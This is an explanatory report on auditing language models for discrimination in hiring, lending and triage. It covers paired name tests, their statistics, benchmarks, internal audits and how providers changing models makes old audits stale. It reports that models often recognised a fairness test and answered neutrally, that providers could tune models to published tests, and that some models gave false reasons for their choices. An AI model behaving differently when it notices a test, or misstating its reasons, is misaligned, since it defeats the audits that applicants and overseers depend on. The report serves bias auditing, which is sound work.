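The gap was very large for products and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. The human baseline comes from only 13 raters in total, with six for each type of item. The models' tendency to choose the first text could also hide some of their preference for generated text. If a model chose the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and the generated one in 90% of the remaining cases, it would choose generated text only 58% of the time overall.

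The same preference could keep people from getting interviews. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs written by people before generative AI was common and had several models rewrite them. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. For example, a 20% chance would rise to about 25% to 32%. Preferences between CVs rewritten by different models were less consistent, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear pattern.

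*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and assumed that every applicant used AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10. The most favoured writer gained an average of 0.45 points when the evaluators saw only the letter, but the largest gain was 0.12 when they also saw the CV. Small models that people can run free on a laptop did worst in both cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference for its own letters when it could see the CVs.

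In the worst pairing, strong candidates used one of the free models and weaker candidates used a more favoured one, which pushed an extra 1.8 of 25 strong candidates out of the top half. Adding the letters displaced about two of the 25 even when everyone used the same model, so ordinary noise displaced roughly as many strong candidates as the worst pairing added.

The two hiring studies suggest somewhat different explanations. Xu and colleagues think models recognise their own writing. Telling the evaluator to ignore who wrote a CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own writing over human-written CVs by 17% to 63%. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features of the letters, above all how closely they matched the job advert, explained nearly all the differences between writers. If that is right, hiding the source will not help much,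 because the evaluator is reacting to style.

Using a particular chatbot is not a protected characteristic, but a screener's preference for that chatbot's writing could still cause disparate impact if protected groups use it at different rates. Suppose 70% of younger applicants and 50% of older ones use the chatbot, and the screener passes 30% of applications written with it and 20% of the rest. The screener then passes 27% of younger applicants and 25% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.93. This gap is much smaller than the gap between applicants who use the chatbot and those who write their own applications.

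### Does human review correct the bias?

Employers often rely on a person to catch a tool's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Their experiment suggests that human review is a poor safeguard, and Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough.

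Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a CV database for people to contact. Since 2023, a model has also given them an optional list of 100 recommended candidates. If Jobindex had simply contacted the model's top choices, women would have been 0.70 times as likely as men to hear from a recruiter. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters ignored the list and 0.85 when they looked at it and then searched for more people themselves.

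The recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the job's industry and difficulty, so the type of vacancy may explain some of the improvement. The baseline is also every CV in the database, whatever the person's occupation, so the ratio could fall below 1 without any discrimination if most vacancies were in male-dominated fields. The system ranked CVs rather than generating text.

The two studies also gave reviewers different options and information. The Danish recruiters were professionals who could look beyond the model's list, and Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender. The ratio was 0.79 among people they contacted from the list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards. Participants in the American experiment could choose only from five applicants, whose CVs gave strong clues to race. Reviewers therefore seem more likely to correct bias if they can search for other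 candidates and do not see clues to race or gender, although neither study tested these conditions separately.

The evidence that training people helps is weaker. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing applicants. Selections that went against stereotypes rose by up to 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Hiring experience and knowledge of AI made no clear difference. People who rated the advice as poor still largely followed it when it favoured non-White applicants for well-paid jobs.

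Noticing bias may help people resist it. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations once they saw the bias in them. In Wilson and colleagues' own study, participants who considered the advice unimportant changed their decisions by 4% on average when it strongly matched familiar stereotypes, but by 49% when it strongly contradicted them. Reviewers may be able to resist a bias they recognise but may miss an unfamiliar one.

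Asking reviewers to decide before they see a tool's advice does not fully protect them from its bias. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, participants judged faces before seeing a classifier's answer, yet changed their own answer in about a third of the cases where the classifier disagreed. Their first answers also became more biased as the experiment went on. To find out whether its reviewers correct a tool's bias, an employer has to compare selection rates before and after their review.

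## How to test a generative model for discriminatory output

A paired test gives the model two inputs that differ only in a group signal, such as a name. It can find some kinds of bias before real people apply, whereas an employer that compares selection rates learns about bias only afterwards. If the answers across many pairs consistently favour one group, the signal is the likely cause.

### Setting up the test

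The tester starts by choosing which use to test, which groups to compare and which outcome to measure. For a hiring tool, these might be screening CVs for office jobs, Black and White applicants, and the share of each group that the tool passes. The test should use the product's own system prompt and answer format, because both can change the result.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tried six ways of asking four open models to judge CVs. They added or removed qualifications and checked whether the answers changed. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected the changes better than yes-or-no decisions did. For one software job, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave a CV fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the CV lost three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted it every time. A yes-or-no test could likewise miss the effect of changing the candidate's name. Testers should therefore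 measure the outcome the employer acts on, and also record scores if the tool can give them.

When a model compares two CVs side by side, their order can also affect its choice. Two of the four models chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. If a tester always listed the White-sounding name first, the result would mostly measure the effect of order, so the tester has to run each pair in both orders.

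The tester then builds the inputs, usually by attaching different names to the same CVs. A test needs many names per group, because any one name also hints at age or social class. Finally, the tester collects the model's answers, including those for control pairs, in which the same CV is submitted twice under the same name. If the model gives different answers in 4% of control pairs, a 6% disagreement rate between Black and White names is mostly noise.

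### A worked example

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao and colleagues built four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 American adverts for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model assessed one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

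GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, made the same decision about both applicants in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it favoured the applicant with the White-sounding name 953 times and the one with the Black-sounding name 443 times. The gap in pass rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a gap. It ignores the pairs that agree, because they contain no information about which group the model favours. If names made no difference, the disagreements should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test statistic is:

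χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of disagreements in each direction, and subtracting 1 slightly corrects for the counts being whole numbers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the result is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so it is not a plausible explanation here.

The four pairs for each advert are not fully independent, so treating them as if they were can make a result look more certain than it is. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole adverts, and got a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating all the pairs as independent gives almost the same interval, so the dependence hardly matters in this case.

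The McNemar statistic grows with the number of pairs as well as the size of the bias, so a large value does not necessarily mean a large bias. GPT-3.5-turbo passed 91% of applicants overall, about 90% of those with Black-sounding names and 92% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.98. Its rejection rate was about a quarter higher for Black-sounding names. Claude 3 Haiku passed 25% of applicants and favoured women by 5.80 percentage points, giving men an impact ratio of 0.79. Measured by impact ratio, which New York's bias audits report, Claude 3 Haiku's gap looks far worse than GPT-3.5-turbo's.

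The base rate also complicates comparisons with people. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found at large American employers. But the model passed nearly everyone, unlike real employers. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, so few applicants got callbacks that a gap of 3.2 points meant applicants with White-sounding names got 50% more of them.

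Results for six of the models show how much the gaps vary:

| Model | Applicants passed in the race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 2.12, favours White | 1.92, favours men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | Not significant | 5.80, favours women |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | 3.01, favours Black | 0.84, favours women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 44% | 1.04, favours Black | 2.12, favours women |
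| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 78% | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | 1.60, favours Black | 0.67, favours women |

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black-sounding names. Of the 12 that also took the gender test, ten favoured women.

These results apply to a narrow set-up. The models gave one-word answers, and Gao and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models, although an employer's tool might well use it. Names were also the only signal of a candidate's group, so the test could not detect bias triggered by dialect or a career break.

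The test settings may affect the results more than the applicants' names do. GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, even though the paper describes the same prompt and adverts for both. A comparison within pairs can still be fair when the overall pass rate changes like this, but the gap may not stay the same in another set-up.

### How many pairs a test needs

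The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth finding and on how often the model treats the two applicants differently. A good approximation is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²

Here d is the share of pairs that disagree and g is the gap. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size g if it exists. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.8% of pairs disagreed, so detecting a one-percentage-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.01², or about 4,500 pairs.

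Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs, about 18,000. Less consistent models also need more pairs. Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent results on 15.2% of pairs, so detecting a one-point gap with it would take about 11,900. Pairing still saves a lot of work, because comparing two separate sets of CVs at a 91% pass rate would take about 12,800 CVs in each set.

An employer that runs 200 pairs can reliably detect only gaps of about 4.8 points or more at GPT-3.5-turbo's rate of disagreement. It would probably miss the 2.12-point gap and might then report that its tool showed no significant bias.

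### What a result of "no bias" is worth

A test that finds no significant gap may have been too small to detect one. The margin of error shows how large a gap the test could have missed. For GPT-5.4 mini, Gao and colleagues' margin runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black-sounding names to 0.21 points in favour of White-sounding ones. That rules out a gap of half a point in either direction, at least in their set-up, which is much stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone.

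An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking claimants together. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant gap in any of their 36 planned comparisons.

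They then planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to see what the test could detect. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.10 places as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller gap included zero. The largest penalty in the aid study was 0.067 places, so the original test could easily have missed it. After collecting more data on hiring, they could rule out a penalty of that size there, but not in lending or triage.

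The study also shows how a badly designed test can produce a false result. When the models ranked four copies of one application under names from four ethnic groups, the result was a tie every time. The same happened when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the models were asked afterwards what the request was for, their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie in such a test is therefore very little evidence of how a model ranks real applicants, who are never identical.

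Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker applications and giving each ethnic group the same number at every level of quality. The models' output then identified it as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. In these rankings, being listed first helped an applicant about twice as much as the largest group effect, although the margins of error overlap.

Another apparent effect came from their own mistake. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points worse on a five-point scale. But they had attached the two groups of names to different applications in that part of the test, and comparing equivalent applications cut the difference to 0.01.

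### Stereotype benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that lets researchers compare models. Three are especially common in work on bias:

| Benchmark | Typical item | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | Two sentences that call people in trailer parks, or people in mansions, alcoholics | How often the stereotyped sentence is more probable |
| StereoSet | A sentence about a group with a stereotyped or a contrary ending | How often the stereotyped version is more probable |
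| Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) | A short scene and a multiple-choice question about the people in it | Correct answers, and whether the wrong ones follow stereotypes |

CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of stereotype, according to *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026). BBQ has 58,492 questions. Yahia and colleagues used all of them, while a popular public leaderboard uses 1,000.

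Benchmarks cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but they may not measure what their names suggest. In one BBQ-style question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be reproducing a stereotype, or it may just be bad at detecting missing information.

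Accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly, and its 20 errors split evenly between stereotyped and contrary answers. Another answers 90 correctly, but all 10 of its errors follow the stereotype. Only the second model leans towards stereotypes, even though it is more accurate.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that across 53 models, rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Gender and race scores on the same benchmark also tended to be more alike than gender scores on two different benchmarks, which suggests that question design mattered more than the group the questions were about. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

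Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Bias may be several loosely related things, in which case good tests of different kinds should disagree. Desai and colleagues also did not adjust for general ability, which raises scores on many tests at once. Either way, a high BBQ score is poor evidence that a model will treat job applicants equally.

### Scoring stories and other open-ended text

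To test a product that writes text, the tester can sample many answers to a realistic request and count how often a given feature appears. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked models for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do one of 40 jobs. They generated 30 or 64 stories per job and used the pronouns to decide whether each story was about a boy or a girl.

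The way a tester averages scores can change the result. Suppose 27 of 30 stories about engineers feature boys, and 27 of 30 about nurses feature girls. The share of boys minus the share of girls is 0.8 for engineers and −0.8 for nurses. The average is zero, so the stories show no overall skew toward boys or girls. But if the tester drops the minus signs before averaging, the result is 0.8, which shows strong stereotyping by occupation.

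The second measure can also show bias where there is none. If a model features boys and girls equally often, 30 stories will rarely split exactly 15 to 15, and dropping the minus signs makes every chance imbalance count as bias. Such a model would score about 0.14 with 30 stories per job and 0.10 with 64. Testers therefore need to compare the score with the one expected from chance alone, and use the same number of samples for every model.

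Lum and colleagues tested whether short benchmark-style tests predict bias in realistic tasks. They had the models write stories, profiles of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. In nine comparisons using the realistic tasks, it was the least biased only twice, compared with an average of three times for a size picked at random.

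These results cover only a few models, all of them now old, so they are weak evidence that benchmarks never help. But results were also inconsistent across the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories would not have justified confidence in the customer profiles. Testers should therefore test the specific task they care about, such as writing reference letters.

Testers can easily count pronouns, but judging whether a letter makes someone sound weak is harder, so they often have another language model grade the answers. In Desai and colleagues' data, benchmarks graded by a model ranked the tested models similarly even when the benchmarks were supposed to measure different things. Part of a score may therefore reflect the grading method, so testers should also have people grade a sample of the answers.

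### Tests with thousands of names

Entity-based tests extend the paired test from personal names to well-known people, countries and companies. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) wrote sentences in which the text alone determines the right answer. For example, if a country's funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for proof, a model should call the country's plan "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. They swapped in different names and measured how far each name moved the answer from the average for all names.

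One study collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 models, across 12 tasks and three languages. The models' answers were more favourable to Western countries than to countries in the Global South, and to left-wing politicians than to right-wing ones. Prompts in Chinese and Russian produced smaller differences than English ones, but in the same direction. Training models to follow instructions also reduced the differences without reversing them.

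A language model wrote the sentences, so the researchers checked them against real news, social media and financial text. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation between bias scores from the artificial sentences and those from real text ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the artificial sentences produce much the same ranking of names as real ones.

It is harder to judge from the scores how much harm a model would do. They are measured in standard deviations, which show how much the answers to a sentence normally vary between names. Suppose a model gives the right answer about 99% of the time for every country, and the standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points. A country at 98.8% would get a score of −1, even though no decision would change. With 1.9 billion data points, almost any difference is also statistically significant.

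Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may also reflect knowledge about the countries and companies rather than prejudice. The test covered only open models and tasks with fixed answers. It is most useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to look for, which a tester can then examine in a realistic product.

### Does the screener pick the better candidate?

A screener that chose applicants by coin toss would pass a paired test, since names would make no difference on average. It would also be useless. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore tested whether models recognise the better of two candidates. They started with 186 real job adverts and had language models write CVs that met the requirements. They then removed required qualifications from some copies and added preferred ones to others,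 so that one CV in each pair was clearly better. The models could choose either candidate or decline to choose:

| Model | Correct when CVs differ by one qualification | Correct when they differ by three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The ranges cover CVs written by two models. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest scores for small differences, but in 94% of its errors it declined to choose. Llama 3.1 8B mostly erred by choosing the weaker candidate. If a person reviews the undecided cases, Llama 3.3 70B may do less damage despite its lower score.

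Castleman and colleagues also gave the models equally qualified candidates from different groups, where the right response was to decline to choose. For software jobs, Llama 3.3 70B declined 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. Some models justified their choice with false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. When the CVs mentioned the candidate's group, for example through an award from a professional association, models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of cases and candidates from the other groups in 24% on average.

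A model that declines to choose too often can look very fair on pairs of equal candidates, so both tests are needed. Good results on both may still be too optimistic, because on real CVs from Reddit the models picked the better candidate an average of 9 percentage points less often.

### Separating job-related causes from proxies

Paired tests hold qualifications constant, whereas real groups often differ in education and experience. *PopResume*, the study that built CVs from population statistics, splits the resulting gap in scores into three parts:

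total gap = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through name and address

Suppose qualifications raise men's average score by 2 points relative to women's, names and addresses lower it by 0.5, and a direct effect of gender lowers it by 1.5. The total gap is zero, so an audit that measured only the total would detect none of these effects.

Yu and colleagues estimated these effects in 120 combinations of job, model, CV format and protected characteristic. In six combinations, the direct and indirect effects cancelled each other out in this way. In another six, the gap came only through qualifications. In 53, both qualifications and proxies had a significant effect. Adding a photo increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

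The direct effects should be interpreted with caution because they appeared in 49 of the 80 cases where the CV had no photo and did not state the applicant's sex or race. A model can only react to what is in the CV, so a "direct" effect in these cases must come from something the analysis did not fully capture. Names are one likely source, since the method merges rare categories into broader groups and could lose some of the information in a particular name. Yu and colleagues suggest planting a known bias to check whether their method recovers it, but they have not yet done so.

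### Queries from outside and tests from inside

Most auditors can only send queries to a model and read its answers. This works for commercial products, but thousands of queries can be expensive. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost in *Audit Me If You Can* by choosing each query based on the answers so far. Their software trains two small stand-in models that fit those answers, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. It then sends the audited model the texts on which the two disagree most, because those answers narrow the range of possible gaps fastest.

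For a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary balanced sampling. For GPT-4.1 mini, which scored professional biographies, it needed 340 instead of 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the reduction was much smaller, from 212 queries to 148. The method also requires a large set of texts with known correct answers and group labels, which many auditors do not have.

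An auditor with access to a model's internal calculations can test it without relying on names. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) found the direction in a model's activations that represents gender or race, pushed the activations along it from one group towards the other, and measured how much the decision changed. Karvonen and Marks instead removed such directions to reduce bias. In one credit-scoring test, swapping the stated gender changed Llama 3.1's result by less than 1%, while the internal test showed an effect of 5%.

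The most striking result came from Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts. It judged imaginary defendants from a single statement, much as in Hofmann and colleagues' trials:

| Test | Effect on the conviction rate of Black compared with White defendants |
|---|---|
| Query with a statement in dialect | 2.9 points higher |
| Query that states the defendant's race | 14.7 points lower |
| Internal test, race direction taken from dialect texts | 19.7 points higher |
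| Internal test, race direction taken from texts about racial identity | 4.6 points higher |

Cyberey and colleagues regard the internal method as more robust because its two results are in the same direction. But one result is four times as large as the other, so the auditor's choice of texts still matters a great deal. The results of the two queries may not conflict, since models often treat people better when their race is stated than when it is only hinted at. The internal scores are on a different scale because they measure the model's response to an artificial intervention, rather than a difference between two sets of defendants.

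Internal tests are therefore better for detecting that a model could use a protected characteristic than for measuring how often it will. Cyberey and colleagues found that when the text contained stronger gender cues, the results of querying the model moved closer to those of the internal tests, which supports using internal tests as a warning. They tested only models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

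### Too many tests, or a test everyone knows

An auditor who runs enough tests will eventually find a gap by chance. If 14 models were all unbiased, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false alarm about half the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. Two of Gao and colleagues' nine findings in favour of Black-sounding names, those for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are not statistically significant at this lower threshold.

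The correction makes real gaps easier to miss. With 100 tests, a gap has to be about 3.5 times its standard error to count, instead of 2. A provider could hide a real problem by adding dozens of irrelevant comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran used a milder correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged gaps.

Selective reporting is harder to spot. A tester can try several prompts, names and answer formats and publish only the version with the preferred result, which can exaggerate bias as well as hide it. Roy and colleagues found that Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes had no significant effect, but they also describe a weakened CV that scored 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. With 80 names for each CV, some large differences are likely by chance, and the researchers also found some in the opposite direction.

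The best protection is to commit to the main test before collecting data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and to report all other results as secondary. *Qistas* (2026) provides a ready-made protocol of this kind for language models. If the plan is public, readers can see whether the tester later changed the question.

A provider can still prepare for a test that is fixed in advance. Gao and colleagues took their names from published lists, and the questions in the main benchmarks are public. A developer could train a model to treat those names equally without changing how it responds to other names, dialects or addresses. Cyberey and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to do this. A model can also be trained on the test by accident, if a web crawl picks it up. China's standard makes preparation even easier because it has providers assemble their own question banks.

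Auditors can publish the method but keep the test items secret, or write new ones each time. Castleman and colleagues' procedure generates fresh CVs from current job adverts, so a model cannot have seen them in training. Auditors can also run the published test and a new one of similar difficulty on the same model. If the gap is near zero on the published names but two points on new ones, the developer has probably tuned the model to the published test without removing the bias.

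## Monitoring after release and why audit results expire

Providers can replace a model, adjust its filters or change the software that runs it, often without telling the companies that use it. An employer can then have a sound audit report on a model it no longer uses.

### The same test over 13 months

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one audit to see how long its results would last. Language models played a venture capitalist who reads a start-up's pitch, decides whether to invest and names an amount. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Half the profiles listed Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest listed less prestigious universities in the same countries. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and models from five providers in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

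The preference for elite universities persisted. Graduates of these universities received more money on average in all 16 runs of the main pitch. In October 2026, six models each judged six different pitches, and the premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models themselves did not last, and their successors showed premiums of different sizes. The table gives the average extra investment for elite graduates, counting a refusal to invest as zero:

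| Model in September 2025 | Premium | What happened to it | Successor in September 2026 | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | €16,950 | Still available, shutdown set for January 2027 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | Google shut it down in June 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 | Its host withdrew the access Facchini had used in May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | €75,055 |
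| Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | Mistral Large 2512 | €19,691 |

Only DeepSeek's change in the premium remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Its bias also shifted from how much money founders received toward whether they were funded at all. The older model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others, and the newer one 33 points more often. Among founders who got funding, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who tracked only that gap would have reported an improvement.

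### Changed models and replaced models

Facchini distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it runs, for example through new filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model. According to Google's changelog of 8 October 2026, for instance, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had released the older model eight weeks earlier.

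GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models that Facchini could retest under the same name. When Facchini reran the same prompts a year later, the elite premium had fallen to €12,966 and an advantage for French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects in the test changed more than chance would plausibly explain. However, no single change was significant after correction when Facchini allowed for the small number of names, so the evidence that the effects changed overall is stronger than the evidence that any particular effect did.

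Version drift is the likely cause, but Facchini could not rule out that OpenAI had served a different model under the same name, because the 2025 responses did not record which model produced them.

Some changes between two audits are noise, so Facchini ran GPT-4.1 again after five more weeks. The model's elite premium had changed about ten times as much over the year as it did in those five weeks, but its premium for female founders had changed no more over the year than in the five weeks. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that audits of medical models rarely check how often answers change when the input stays the same.

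Claude Fable 5.1 changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year. Its elite premium rose from about €36,700 to €71,100, although the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated the run only once, so the rise could be a lasting shift or the result of an unusual day.

Facchini concludes that bias persists across a whole class of models, while the evidence from an audit expires. The claim about audit evidence is convincing, but the claim about bias rests on one investment scenario and one unusually stable bias, the elite premium, which Facchini chose because it was large and common to all the models. Education is also not a protected characteristic, and an investor might have a defensible reason to consider it.

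Other biases have been less stable. In the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, earlier OpenAI models favoured White-sounding names, GPT-4o mini slightly favoured Black-sounding ones, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) reports that bias did not fall steadily across five generations of GPT models and often rebounded in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Facchini suggests auditing a provider's whole line of models instead of one model at a time. That might work for the elite premium, but an audit of OpenAI's line in 2023 would have been wrong about the direction of racial bias in its next models.

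### How much warning users get

OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months' notice before they retire a generally available model. According to Facchini, they gave about three months for GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411. Anthropic promises 60 days. Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models, promises two to three weeks, or three days if it redirects requests to another model. Google states no minimum for stable models, but it announced the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash three and a half months ahead.

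These notice periods are all shorter than a year, which is how long New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and most of the notice periods are on web pages that providers can edit.

Smaller changes may come without warning. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each one company's connection to one model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token (word fragment) of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Almost all involved open-weight models, which anyone can download but many customers use through a hosting company. When the researchers asked about the changes, two hosts refused to give details and two other companies did not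 reply.

Endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times per year. If changes occur randomly at that rate, an endpoint has about a 58% chance of changing at least once in the year after an audit. But the rate varied a lot between companies, and the researchers detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A detected change also doesn't necessarily affect bias.

Most endpoints do not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. In one case, the host's public changelog confirmed that the host had replaced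 a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

### A monitoring loop

A deployer cannot stop a provider from changing a model, but it can check what the change did to its own product. For an employer that screens CVs, a reasonable routine would be:

1. Record the exact model version, system prompt and settings behind every decision.
2. Rerun a fixed set of paired CVs and compare the results with the last run.
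3. Sample real decisions and compare pass rates between groups.
4. Give applicants and staff an easy way to complain, and record what they report.
5. Compare all of this with thresholds set in advance.
6. If a result crosses a threshold, find out what changed.
7. Correct the problem, or stop using the tool until someone can.
8. Retest with new CVs before putting the tool back into use, and keep monitoring.

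Fixed pairs are good at showing change because the inputs are the same each time, but they cannot detect disparate impact from a neutral rule, such as rejecting everyone with a career break. Records of real decisions can reveal this impact. Complaints may reveal problems that nobody thought to test, although applicants rarely know how the tool scored anyone else.

Thresholds should cover both the size of a gap and the strength of the evidence for it. A large gap in a small sample should lead to a larger test.

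An investigator should first check whether the employer's own prompt, search tool or filter has changed. If not, running the old and new model versions on the same pairs can show whether the model is the cause. This works only while the old version is available, but an employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the old version indefinitely.

### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

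An employer that runs an ordinary significance test every week will probably get an alarm within a year even if its tool is fair. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Retesting the cumulative results each week instead lowers this chance to about one in three.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check as often as they like. It works like an imaginary gambler who starts with a score of 1 and bets that the tool is biased. After each pair, the auditor updates the score:

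new score = old score × (1 + λ × difference)

Suppose the auditor suspects a bias in favour of White-sounding names. The difference is 1 if only the applicant with the White-sounding name passes, −1 if only the other applicant passes, and 0 if the tool treats both alike. The stake, λ, sets how much the gambler risks. With λ = 0.3, a difference of 1 multiplies the score by 1.3, a difference of −1 multiplies it by 0.7, and a difference of 0 leaves it unchanged.

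If the tool is fair, disagreements are equally likely to go either way. The average multiplier is then (1.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 1, so the gambler has no expected gain. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the gambler could profit on average from a fair game by stopping at 20. An alarm at 20 therefore limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, however many times the auditor checks the score.

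GPT-3.5-turbo's hiring decisions, whose 1,396 disagreements split 953 to 443 in favour of White-sounding names, show how quickly the test can work. Because the multipliers compound, the calculation uses logarithms:

average growth = (953 × ln 1.3 + 443 × ln 0.7) / 1,396 = 0.0659

disagreements needed = ln 20 / 0.0659 ≈ 45

For example, 31 disagreements in one direction and 14 in the other give a score of 1.3³¹ × 0.7¹⁴, or about 23. Only 5.8% of pairs produced a disagreement, so 45 disagreements take about 780 pairs. An employer that tested 100 new pairs a week would get an alarm after about eight weeks on average, though a wait of 75 disagreements would not be unusual.

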